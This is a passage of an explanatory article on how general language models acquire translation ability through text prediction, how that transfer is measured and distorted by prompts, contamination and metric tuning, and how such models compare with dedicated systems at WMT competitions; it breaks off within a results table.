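# Why language models can translate without being trained on translation, and where such transfer stops

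## What does it mean for a model to do a task it was not trained for?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its developers adjust it until it becomes good at guessing what comes next in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. They don't train it specifically to translate, yet it can, and for many pairs of languages it competes with systems built only for translation. Researchers call this transfer, meaning competence at one task that comes from training on something else. Transfer from text prediction is uneven. Models also learned to do arithmetic, write programs and summarise this way, but for years they played chess poorly.

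Translation is a good case to study, partly for historical reasons. Balashov (2025), in *Translation in the Wild*, points out that the main inventions behind today's language models came out of machine translation research within about three years. One of them was the transformer, the network design nearly all of these models use. So the field already had test sets, scoring methods and strong specialised systems when general models began to translate. Translations are also easy to recognise, so a researcher can search the training text for them, count them and remove them. This is much harder for something like reasoning.

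### Predicting the next token

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), used a list of 50,257 tokens, built up from single bytes by merging sequences that often occur together. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a list of about 262,000 tokens for Google's Gemma 3 that treats languages other than English more evenly. The same passage usually takes a different number of tokens in different languages (*Large Language Models*, 2026), so a model cannot translate by swapping tokens one for one.

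At each position the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that really follows, and adds up a penalty called the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and the bar means "given the earlier tokens". The penalty for a token is zero if the model gave it probability 1, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. After each batch of text, training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, slightly to lower the loss.

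Suppose the training text contains the sentence *"Le chat dort" means "the cat sleeps"*, and each of the last three words is one token. A model with good English and no French might give "the" a probability of 0.1, "cat" 0.001 and "sleeps" 0.01. Its loss on these words, the sum of their negative natural logarithms, would be 2.3 + 6.9 + 4.6 = 13.8. A model that can translate the French might give the same words 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, for a loss of about 1.0. These figures are invented, but being able to translate lowers the loss wherever a translation follows its original. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes this argument about GPT-2, whose training text included the French patent notice "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" followed by its English translation.

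### How a dedicated translation system differs

A dedicated translation system learns from parallel data, meaning texts paired with their translations, usually sentence by sentence. For a good English–German system, Balashov describes tens of millions of such pairs, from sources like European Parliament proceedings, translated news and film subtitles. The network has somewhere between 100 million and 10 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models. One half, the encoder, processes the source sentence; the other half, the decoder, produces the translation. The loss is

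$$L = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

where $x$ is the whole source sentence and $y_1$ to $y_m$ are the tokens of its translation. Every term in the sum concerns translation. A general model's training text consists overwhelmingly of monolingual data, text in one language with no translation beside it, so terms of this kind make up a sliver of its total loss, and nothing marks them out from the rest.

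The two formulas are still similar, and Radford and colleagues based an argument on this similarity. Suppose a single string contains an instruction, an English sentence and its French translation, in that order. The dedicated system's loss is the general model's loss counted over only the French part. A model that reached the lowest possible loss on the whole string would therefore also reach the lowest possible loss on the translation. So in principle, a model can learn to translate through general text prediction, without anyone marking which tokens are the answer.

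The paper calls this setting "slightly toy." Its preliminary experiments confirmed that large enough models learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. The argument covers only strings that contain a translation, so it does not show that a model could learn to translate from text that contains none.

### Pretraining, post-training and prompts

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction on a huge body of text. The 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 was pretrained on 14 trillion tokens. The resulting pretrained model, often called a base model, continues whatever text a user gives it.

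Commercial developers then post-train the model. They fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards the answers that scored well. For Gemma 3, the rewards included ones for helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning and multilingual ability.

To get a translation out of a raw pretrained model, a user writes the beginning of a document in which a translation would naturally come next. This beginning is the prompt. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, used a common template: the source language's name, a colon, the text, then the target language's name and a colon. With a sentence that Radford and colleagues found in GPT-2's training text, it looks like this:

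```
French: Je ne suis pas un imbecile.
English:
```

If training has gone well, the most probable continuation is something like "I'm not a fool." The template works partly because people write this way. Briakou and colleagues found that labels such as "French:" were among those that most often preceded translations in the ordinary text Google used to train PaLM, its 540-billion-weight model.

This is zero-shot prompting: the prompt contains no worked examples. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved cases first. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces the example that OpenAI used to explain the idea for GPT-3:

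```
Translate English to French:
sea otter => loutre de mer
peppermint => menthe poivrée
cheese =>
```

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples of a task, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could process at once. The examples change only the text on which the model bases its predictions, while its weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training.

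"Zero-shot" has a second meaning. *Deep Learning for Physicists* defines zero-shot learning as performing tasks that the model has not explicitly encountered during training. This definition concerns the training data, whereas Brown and colleagues' definition concerns only the prompt. A model trained on millions of translations can still translate zero-shot in the prompt sense. From here on, "zero-shot" has the prompt sense.

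Before post-training, models can also fail to follow a plain request. Balashov retells a case in which a user gave GPT-3 the prompt "Translate French to English:" with a French sentence, and the model continued with another French sentence. This was a plausible prediction, since French sentences are mostly followed by more French. Post-training largely removes such failures. Google's recommended prompt for its translation model TranslateGemma is simply a description of a professional translator's job and a request for the translation without commentary.

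Balashov concludes that instruction training plays a minor role, making an existing ability easier to elicit. His best evidence is that three early models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and BLOOM, translated before anyone had tuned them to follow instructions. This shows that the ability can exist without post-training. But post-training can now include a great deal of translation, so the evidence from early models doesn't establish how much of a current model's quality comes from pretraining.

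### Three meanings of "not trained on translation"

Saying that a model was "not trained for translation" can mean that it had no translation objective, that nobody deliberately gave it translations, or that its training text contained no translations at all. Writers easily shift between these meanings. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), for instance, attributes raw models' translation ability to repeated exposure to bilingual snippets, and in the same passage describes the models as not explicitly trained for translation. Both statements can be true, but a reader would be wrong to take the second to mean that the models had no examples.

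In the first sense, a model was not trained for a task if its loss or reward was not designed for that task. This is true of raw pretrained models generally. Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3's single objective was not designed for any particular task.

The second concerns what the developers chose to include in the training data. GPT-2's developers left translations out and also removed web pages that were not in English. PaLM's developers did not deliberately add translation examples either. A recent and very clear case is *Copy First, Translate Later*, in which Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights from scratch on nine languages. Half of the text sequences were English, and the other eight languages shared the rest equally. They used no cross-lingual objective and no targeted parallel data. By the end of training, the model could translate 32.1%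 of the single words in their test.

But a "raw" model does not necessarily fit the second meaning. The Gemma Team added both monolingual and parallel data to Gemma 3's pretraining, so the model was trained on deliberately supplied translations even before post-training.

The third meaning is the strongest, and no model named so far meets it. Some French remained in GPT-2's training text after filtering, often with an English gloss beside it, and Körner and colleagues found small amounts of parallel text in their own corpus. Text in two languages that enters the training data unintentionally is usually called incidental bilingualism. Its absence is very hard to prove. Briakou and colleagues' method could detect translated sentences but nothing shorter, so it would miss a remark that the French for "perfume" is "parfum", and GPT-2's training text contained remarks of this kind.

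| Model | No translation objective | No translations deliberately supplied | No translations in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | true | true | false |
| PaLM (2022) | true | true | false |
| Körner and colleagues' model (2026) | true | true | false |
| Gemma 3, pretraining only (2025) | true | false | false |
| TranslateGemma (2026) | false | false | false |
| Dedicated translation system | false | false | false |

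*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes general models that were later trained explicitly to translate. The team fine-tuned the released Gemma 3 models on parallel data, some of it translated by humans and much of it by another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each chosen source text, Gemini produced 128 candidate translations, and the team kept the one with the highest automatic quality score. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward accurate and natural-sounding translation. On one automatic measure, where lower is better, the largest model's average score over 55 language pairs fell from 4.04 to 3.09.

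Outsiders cannot fill in the table for most commercial models, because their makers do not publish the full training mixture. Balashov thinks there is little doubt that instruction training includes translation tasks, and adds that models may also have learned from translation requests typed into the free versions of earlier ones. In *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained their models from scratch because they could not be sure what downloadable models had already learned from parallel data. For a current commercial model, it is sensible to assume that the third meaning is false and that the first two may well be false too, so its translations are weak evidence about what text prediction alone can do. Older raw models and models built for experiments are much better evidence, even where they translate worse.

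### Two possible explanations

We still need to explain why GPT-2, PaLM and Körner and colleagues' model could all translate to some degree without a translation objective or a deliberate supply of translations.

One explanation is that models learn from translations that appear incidentally in web text. Next-token prediction rewards learning from them, as the cat sentence illustrates. Briakou and colleagues found such translations in PaLM's training data for all 44 languages they examined. On this view, the model's ability to translate is not very mysterious, because its training data included examples of the task.

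Balashov doubts that this fully explains the ability to translate. Corresponding sentences on a web page usually have other text between them, which makes them poorly suited to next-token prediction, and they form a very small part of the data. Neither objection is decisive, because a transformer can connect passages that are paragraphs apart if both fit into the text it processes at once, and a small fraction of trillions of tokens is still a lot of text.

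The other explanation is shared structure between languages. An English article on climate change and a German one on "Klimawandel" may never appear together in training, but they mention many of the same names, dates and events in similar relations to one another. Balashov suggests that a network can lower its prediction error by linking the two internally, so that it comes to group sentences by meaning more than by language. He calls this global learning, in contrast to local learning from translations that appear close together. To translate, the model would then convert a French sentence into the common representation and produce English from it. But a common representation does not by itself explain why the model responds to the label "English:" after a French sentence by repeating the same meaning in English. Perhaps it learns to do so from a few translation examples hidden in the training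 data.

So both explanations can be partly right, and Balashov expects them to reinforce each other during training. But they predict different results if researchers remove the translations from the training text, retrain the model and measure how well it translates. If the ability comes almost entirely from hidden examples, it should collapse in models of every size. If shared structure matters, some of the ability should survive, and Balashov expects more to survive in larger models.

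## How is transfer measured, and what can distort the measurement?

To find out how much translation ability remains when translations are removed from the training text, researchers need a way to score translations and need to know what else can affect the score. A misleading prompt can lower it, and test sentences that appeared in the training text can raise it.

### Scoring a translation

The most common score is BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. A program compares a system's output with a human translation, called the reference. It works out what share of the output's single words also occur in the reference, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, times a penalty for output that is too short:

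$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word sequences that match, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday" and the system produces "The committee will publish the report on Friday". Seven of the eight words match; the second "the" doesn't count because the reference has only one. Five of the seven two-word sequences match, as do three of the six three-word sequences and one of the five four-word sequences. The product of 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5 is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5. The sentences are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty and the BLEU score is 50. If the system had stopped after "The committee will publish", all its sequences would match, but the brevity penalty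 would multiply the score by $e^{-1}$, reducing it to 37.

This method can score a mistranslation above a good translation. "The committee's report is due out on Friday" is a good translation, but it scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. "The committee will *not* publish its report on Friday" reverses the meaning but scores 60. In practice, researchers add up the matches over a whole test set before computing the shares, so one zero has less effect, but the bias against rewording remains, and a system that translates freely can score lower than one that stays close to the usual wording.

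A related score, chrF, uses sequences of one to six characters, so "publishes" earns partial credit where the reference has "publish". This helps with languages that have many word endings. If $P$ is the share of the output's sequences found in the reference, and $R$ the share of the reference's sequences found in the output, then

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \cdot \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

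Usually $\beta = 2$, which gives $R$ more weight. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs. All of these scores compare only the wording of the texts. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) note that BLEU and chrF++ have repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

COMET is a neural network trained on translations that people have scored. It takes the source sentence, the output and usually a reference, and predicts the score a person would give, so a good paraphrase can score well. MetricX is a similar network, and some versions need no reference. Their accuracy is uncertain in languages with few human ratings, so the organisers of WMT25, the 2025 round of the field's annual competition, went back to chrF++ for Bhojpuri and Maasai. Metrics that work without a reference can also give high scores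 to fluent text in the wrong language.

Human evaluation is more reliable, and at WMT25 it overrides the automatic ranking. Annotators mark each error in the text, rate its severity, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Thirty-six teams took part, and the organisers also ran models themselves. Because human evaluation is expensive, the budget covered only about 18 systems for each language pair.

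### Designs for measuring transfer

One simple method is to compare a model's zero-shot and few-shot scores. Examples in the prompt don't change the model's weights, so if five of them raise the score a lot, the model probably already had much of the ability and failed to show it without them.

A researcher can also give a general model and a dedicated system the same test. At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate the same documents as dedicated systems such as Meta's NLLB. The test covered 32 language pairs with roughly 37,000 words each, taken from news commentary, social media, speech and literature. All the language models got the same generic instructions, which may have disadvantaged models tuned to a particular prompt. A comparison like this measures translation quality but not transfer, since current models have probably trained on translations.

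Researchers can measure transfer more directly by training twin models of the same size on the same amount of text, with one kind of data present in only one of them. When Briakou and colleagues removed translations from the training data of small versions of PaLM, for example, they added other text to keep the total the same. Training several models this way is expensive. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, cut the computing bill by 53.6% by training one baseline model and branching their altered versions off from its saved checkpoints. Even so, they could afford only one random starting point and one ordering of the data, so small differences between twins could be due to chance.

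### Effective data transferred

Transfer can also be expressed as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models on English text and then fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python. They trained other models of the same sizes on Python alone. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python that a model trained only on Python would have needed to reach the same loss as the pretrained one. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

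$$D_T = k\, (D_F)^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

$D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that encode tokens and their positions. For transfer from text to Python, $k = 19{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, $(3 \times 10^5)^{0.18}$ is about 9.7 and $(4 \times 10^7)^{0.38}$ is about 774, so $D_T$ is about 142 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore equivalent to about 475 times the Python used for fine-tuning. The curve measured for this model gives a factor of about 1,000, so the formula, a fit across many models, can be off by a factor of two at a single point. According to the formula, ten times as many weights would multiply the transferred data by 2.4. Ten times as much Python would multiply it by only 1.5, so pretraining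 matters less, relative to the fine-tuning data, as that data grows.

The formula breaks down when Python data is abundant, and small pretrained models then did worse than models trained only on Python. Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python, so their numbers can't be assumed to hold for French. The measure would still suit translation well, since it would estimate how many translated sentences pretraining can replace. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), models the loss directly as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples, instead of converting the benefit of pretraining into an equivalent amount of data.

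The Python experiment had the same problem as studies of translation, because the "English" text could have contained some Python. Without any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether hidden Python explained this, the researchers mixed in another 0.3% of real Python. They expected this to double the effective amount of Python if hidden Python were the whole explanation. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the original effect was true transfer.

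This is good evidence against 0.3% hidden Python, but it doesn't exclude a smaller amount. The added Python was evidently worth several times its length, perhaps because the model could connect it with what it had learned from English. If hidden Python was worth as much per character, an amount below 0.1% could have produced the original result. Even with a deliberate control, it can be hard to separate the previous section's two explanations, hidden examples and shared structure.

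### When the prompt hides the ability

Briakou and colleagues tested the full PaLM on FLORES, a set of English Wikipedia sentences with human translations into many languages. Its zero-shot translations from English into 44 languages averaged 31.1 chrF with the usual English labels, such as "French:", and 45.0 with each language's own name for itself, such as "Français:".

PaLM often answered in the wrong language when the prompt used English labels and no worked examples. Only 69.1% of its output was in the requested language, compared with 97.2% with native labels. When the prompt contained five worked examples, both kinds of label gave 50.3 chrF and almost all the output was in the right language. The score with English labels and no examples therefore greatly underestimated how well the model could translate.

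The effect of the language labels in a prompt depends on the translation direction and the training text. For translation into English, the choice of label made little difference, though English labels were slightly better. Two-letter codes such as "FR:" helped with French, German, Spanish and Italian, but when they were used for languages with less text, only 3.4% of the output was in the right language. In PaLM's training data, such codes appeared before translations mainly in high-resource languages. So a prompt seems to work when the model has seen similar labels before translations, and a fair zero-shot test must include several prompts.

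### When the test is in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, has the opposite effect. Popular test sets are on the web, and web text goes into pretraining. Kocyigit and colleagues found about 10% of their test examples in their own mixture of public training data. They removed these from the test, trained clean models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and then added the remaining test examples to the training data of copies.

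Training on the test's source sentences together with their translations raised BLEU scores by up to about 9 points for the small model and 30 for the large one. Some of this gain could have been real learning, because the test examples are also good translations. The following year's test, which no model had seen, provided a check. The average gain on the contaminated test was up to 26 points larger than on the clean one, so most of it was memorization. Contamination had the largest lasting effect when it was spread evenly through training, as it probably usually is in real training data.

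Contamination with only the source sentences or only the translations made little difference to the scores. When the training data contained both as separate texts, in different batches, scores rose more than with the translations alone, especially for the larger model. Apparently the models could partly match source sentences with their translations without seeing them side by side. Contamination had no measurable effect for three languages that were not deliberately included in the training mixture.

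Training a model on a test set can make its scores on that set misleading. The developers of Bloomz, a 7-billion-weight model, fine-tuned it on FLORES. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU on FLORES when translating into eight of the languages checked. On other test sets for English into Malayalam, Odia and Tamil, its scores were close to zero.

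Contamination also spreads between languages, because FLORES has the same sentences in all of them. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama on FLORES pairs that always had English on one side, until it had memorised many of them. BLEU then rose by up to 16 points for most pairs without English, though the model had never trained on those pairs. COMET fell for nearly all of them. The model reproduced memorised sentences in the target language and translated the rest worse. This is consistent with the other study, where seeing the translations alone had a weak effect, because this model had learned to produce them in response to a source.

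One way to look for memorisation is to change the names in a sentence. When researchers replaced every name, Bloomz lost 10 to 20 BLEU points, but the uncontaminated Llama also lost about 10. The researchers scored both models against the original reference translations, so even a perfect translation with the new names would have lost points.

Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivar*, tested for memorisation by rewriting both the source sentences and their reference translations. They used GPT-5.5 to move 200 FLORES sentences to other settings by replacing the people, places and institutions, and people who knew the language and the place checked the results. They then had 32 models translate the new sentences into English. Most scored within 2 BLEU points of their result on the original sentences, with an average drop of half a point, but two fell by more than 8. A drop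 may mean that a model memorised the originals or that it finds unfamiliar local names hard, so the test can suggest memorisation but cannot confirm it. For most of the models, the results give little reason to think that memorisation explains their scores.

### Practice with the format

Practising a type of test can also raise a model's score, even if the model has never seen the questions on the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 pretrained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from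 other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a percentage point on each test.

They read this as a sign that newer models had mostly had more practice. For mathematics the evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can learn mathematics from 600,000 problems as well as the format. Their experiment with two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, is more convincing because only the format changed. When the model assigned a probability to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, newer models had no real lead. When the same questions presented the answers as lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points.

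An ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models can show up in much smaller ones after practice on multiple-choice questions. Before this practice, models did no better than guessing on MMLU until they reached roughly the training compute of Pythia 6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights. After 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to near the training compute of Pythia 410M, which is 17 times smaller. The small models' earlier scores made it look as if nothing had transferred to them, but part of their difficulty was with the lettered answer options.

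Pretraining can include practice for a test in ways that are hard for outsiders to detect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to test examples and uses the ranking to choose the training text. This selection favors text that resembles the test, even though the developer adds no test questions.

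Giving every model the same practice before the test makes results more consistent. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 tests. With the shared practice, average agreement between the rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. But the result can depend on the practice material. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on different sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points.

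In Wang and Heckel's alternative, the model practises on one solved problem, then on the test questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this practice, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the lead almost vanished, although one version, trained on the output of a stronger model, kept an advantage. To rule out overfitting, they let models practise on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the results were nearly the same.

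Giving the model thousands of practice translations would defeat the purpose of the experiment, which is to study how it translates without being trained to. A few examples in the prompt work better, because they can show the format and the target language while teaching the model very little vocabulary.

### Systems tuned to the metric

Training a system to score well on COMET or MetricX can raise its score by more than its translations improve. Generating many candidate translations and keeping the one that a metric rates highest can have the same effect without further training. TranslateGemma's developers used this kind of selection to build its training data, so for that model, a gain on an automatic metric is weaker evidence of better translation than a gain in human ratings.

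The WMT25 organisers tried to limit the problem by averaging several learned metrics with scores from two language models acting as judges. They acknowledge that this is only a partial remedy, because the learned metrics tend to agree with one another and some participants had used the organisers' own judging method as a training reward. For English into Egyptian Arabic, a 7-billion-parameter translation system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first overall and had the best MetricX score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. Yet GPT-4.1, as judge, gave Gemini 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0. The disagreement is large enough that the choice of metric can decide whether a general model seems to beat a specialised one. It doesn't prove that anyone tuned a system to a metric, and GPT-4.1's scores may themselves be biased.

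### What a clean test would require

*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) recommends, among other things, new test items, pairs of items that differ in only one respect, controlled training data and suitable control conditions. For translation, controlling the training data is the hard part. Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical models from scratch, only one of them on data that includes translations. In the other model's data, they would have to replace the translations with ordinary text in the same languages, so that it isn't also trained on less French, for example. They would need to repeat this at several model sizes, since Balashov expects larger models to keep more of the ability, and ideally with several random starting points for each.

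Since some translations will slip through any filter, it would help to add known small amounts back to the training data and measure how quickly translation scores rise, much as Hernandez and colleagues did with Python. If a small amount raises scores a lot, the translations that the filter missed could explain why the model trained on filtered data can translate.

Researchers should use test passages newer than the training text and report how often each model answers in the right language separately from how well it translates. They should score the output with a learned metric that was not used in training and have people check a sample. A program that copies the source sentence would be a useful control, because copied names and numbers raise the chrF score without any translation. A dedicated translation system would show what a good score looks like on the same passages.

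Measuring transfer requires both zero-shot and few-shot scores. Few-shot prompts contain example translations, so only a zero-shot score measures what a model can do without seeing any in the prompt. But as PaLM showed, a zero-shot score can greatly underestimate a model's ability. If a model trained without translations translates well with examples but fails without them under every reasonable prompt label, it has probably learned how the languages correspond but not when to translate.

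## How well do language models translate, compared with systems built for it?

In 2019 a general language model could barely translate into French. By 2025 another led most of a translation competition judged by people. Over the same years, developers began deliberately training general models on translations, and most translation specialists switched to adapting general models. The recent results are therefore good evidence of how well these models translate, but the early results are better evidence of transfer.

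### Early results, 2019 to 2024

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, by giving it a few example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence GPT-2 generated as its translation. On a WMT test from 2014, GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat some early systems that had learned from separate French and English texts, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5.

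Even the score of 11.5 was surprising, because the researchers had tried to remove every page that wasn't in English. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of training text, or 0.025%. Systems built from separate texts had typically used about 500 times as much French. GPT-2's good English probably explains much of the difference between the two directions, since a model can guess at an English sentence by recognising names and a few shared words but has to know French to write a French one.

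GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and about 7% of the words in its training text were in languages other than English. Brown and colleagues put 64 example translations in the prompt and compared the BLEU scores with those of the best dedicated systems they knew of:

| Language | GPT-3, into English | Dedicated, into English | GPT-3, out of English | Dedicated, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
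| French | 39.2 | 35.0 | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| German | 40.6 | 40.2 | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| Romanian | 39.5 | 39.9 | 21.0 | 38.5 |

GPT-3 matched or beat the dedicated systems when translating into English, though Brown and colleagues doubted that its two wins meant much, since few strong systems seemed to have competed on those tests. It trailed by 11 to 18 points when translating out of English. They suspected that the gap was largest for Romanian because GPT-3 reused the token list of GPT-2, which was trained almost entirely on English text. GPT-3's scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Its score for French into English rose from 21.2 with no examples to 33.7 with one.

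GPT-3 had far more weights than GPT-2 and was trained on far more foreign-language text, so we can't tell from their scores which difference did more for translation.

Vilar, Freitag and colleagues (2022) gave Google's PaLM a harder test in *Prompting PaLM for Translation*, using newer texts, learned metrics and people who marked the errors. PaLM still trailed the best dedicated systems of the time. Its output was about as fluent as theirs but less accurate, as one would expect of a model trained mainly to continue text plausibly. Quality was the most important feature of the example translations in the prompt. Vilar and colleagues describe PaLM's training text as multilingual but not parallel, although, as noted earlier, the text contained incidental translations.

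By 2024, general models had become a regular part of WMT. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) covers translations that the organisers collected from eight large language models and four online services, as well as the systems that teams entered for 11 language pairs.

### Results on the 2026 test

WMT held its latest round, WMT26, in Budapest on 28 and 29 October (WMT, 2026). In their plan for the year, the organisers promised to have people judge every entry except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary automatic ranking. They also wanted to test how well systems follow instructions, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and to include fewer proprietary models than before.

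Cohere, a developer that entered the competition, published its own comparison on the WMT26 texts in *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026). It used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the accuracy and fluency of each translation without a reference translation. The scores below are averages over all the languages and are separate from the official human ranking.

| System | Type | Score |
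|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | language model tuned for translation | 83.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | general model | 81.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | general model | 81.6 |
| DeepL NextGen | commercial translation service | 81.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | general model | 79.5 |
| Command A+ | general model | 76.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general model | 72.3 |
| Google Translate | commercial translation service | 68.2 |

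In this comparison, the best general models match DeepL and score well above Google Translate, but the ranking varies by language. For European languages, DeepL scored 82.3, slightly above Cohere's own model in its normal mode. For the languages of Asia and the Middle East, Gemma 4 came first with 88.4, although it has only 31 billion weights.

These numbers are best treated as provisional. Cohere chose the competitors and left out the closed models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the table can't show which system is best today. The paper discloses that its main author also helps to organise WMT. The judge is imperfect too. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere compared several metrics with people's annotations of 24,000 translated passages. When an earlier OpenAI model judged which of two translations was better, or whether they were tied, its verdicts matched people's 51% of the time, compared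 with 45% for xCOMET, a relative of COMET. Averages over a whole test are more reliable than single verdicts, but a gap of a point or two means little.

How well Google Translate compares depends heavily on the test. On WMT24++, an older and easier set scored with xCOMET, it got 80.8, slightly more than Cohere's model, but on WMT26 it trailed by 15 points. Both the texts and the metric differ, so the drop could come from harder material, how the judge scores translations, or both.

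The Cohere team also had people look for major errors in the output of one strong, unnamed system in nine widely spoken languages. At least one major error appeared in 24% of passages from the WMT26 texts and 16% of those from the 2024 texts. The 2026 figures ranged from 11.5% for Italian to 37.1% for German. The two evaluations used somewhat different annotators, so the comparison between years is rough. Still, a good current system evidently makes serious mistakes in a sizeable share of difficult passages, even between languages with plenty of training data.

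General models and translation services also have different strengths. When asked to translate a text of about 9,900 words in one request, DeepL scored 56.5 on xCOMET, Cohere's model 48.9, and most of the general models around 20. DeepL may split the text before translating it, but outsiders can't check this. Gemma 4, a general model, was better at following a glossary. It used the required term 92% of the time, compared with 48% for DeepL and 38% for Google Translate. Following a glossary partly depends on following instructions, which general models get a lot of training in.

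*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also uses an automatic metric to rank WMT26 systems alongside human translators. Translators who corrected machine output had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those who translated from scratch. Correcting a machine's draft may produce the best translations, or the metric may give them higher scores for their polish. The paper leaves the question to the human evaluation.

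### What human judges found in 2025

WMT25 provides much firmer evidence, because people judged the translations for about half of its 30 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems. Teams entered 36, in whichever pairs they chose, and the organisers added 20 general or multilingual language models, three anonymous online services and the dedicated translation system NLLB.

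The organisers deliberately made the test hard. For news, speech and social media, they used a neural network to estimate from the source text alone how difficult each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest. They then gave the judges the half of the whole test on which the systems' translations differed most. Most of the material was new, which made it less likely that the models had seen it in training. The English news articles, for example, dated from February 2025, and the English story from April.

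The judges included professional translators, linguists, students and vetted crowd workers. For 14 of the 16 pairs, they used the 0 to 100 scale described earlier. For the other two, English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese, the organisers calculated a penalty from the errors that professional translators marked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or statistically tied with the best, in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Fifteen pairs also had a human translation, and Gemini scored higher than it in nine of them and statistically tied with it in Korean. One of the nine, English into Maasai, means little because both translations scored below 10. The table shows the human judges' scores for seven pairs. The fourth column is the highest-scoring language model that a team had tuned for translation, and the last is ONLINE-B, a commercial service.

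| From English into | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best translation-tuned model | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.4 | not judged |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 | not judged |
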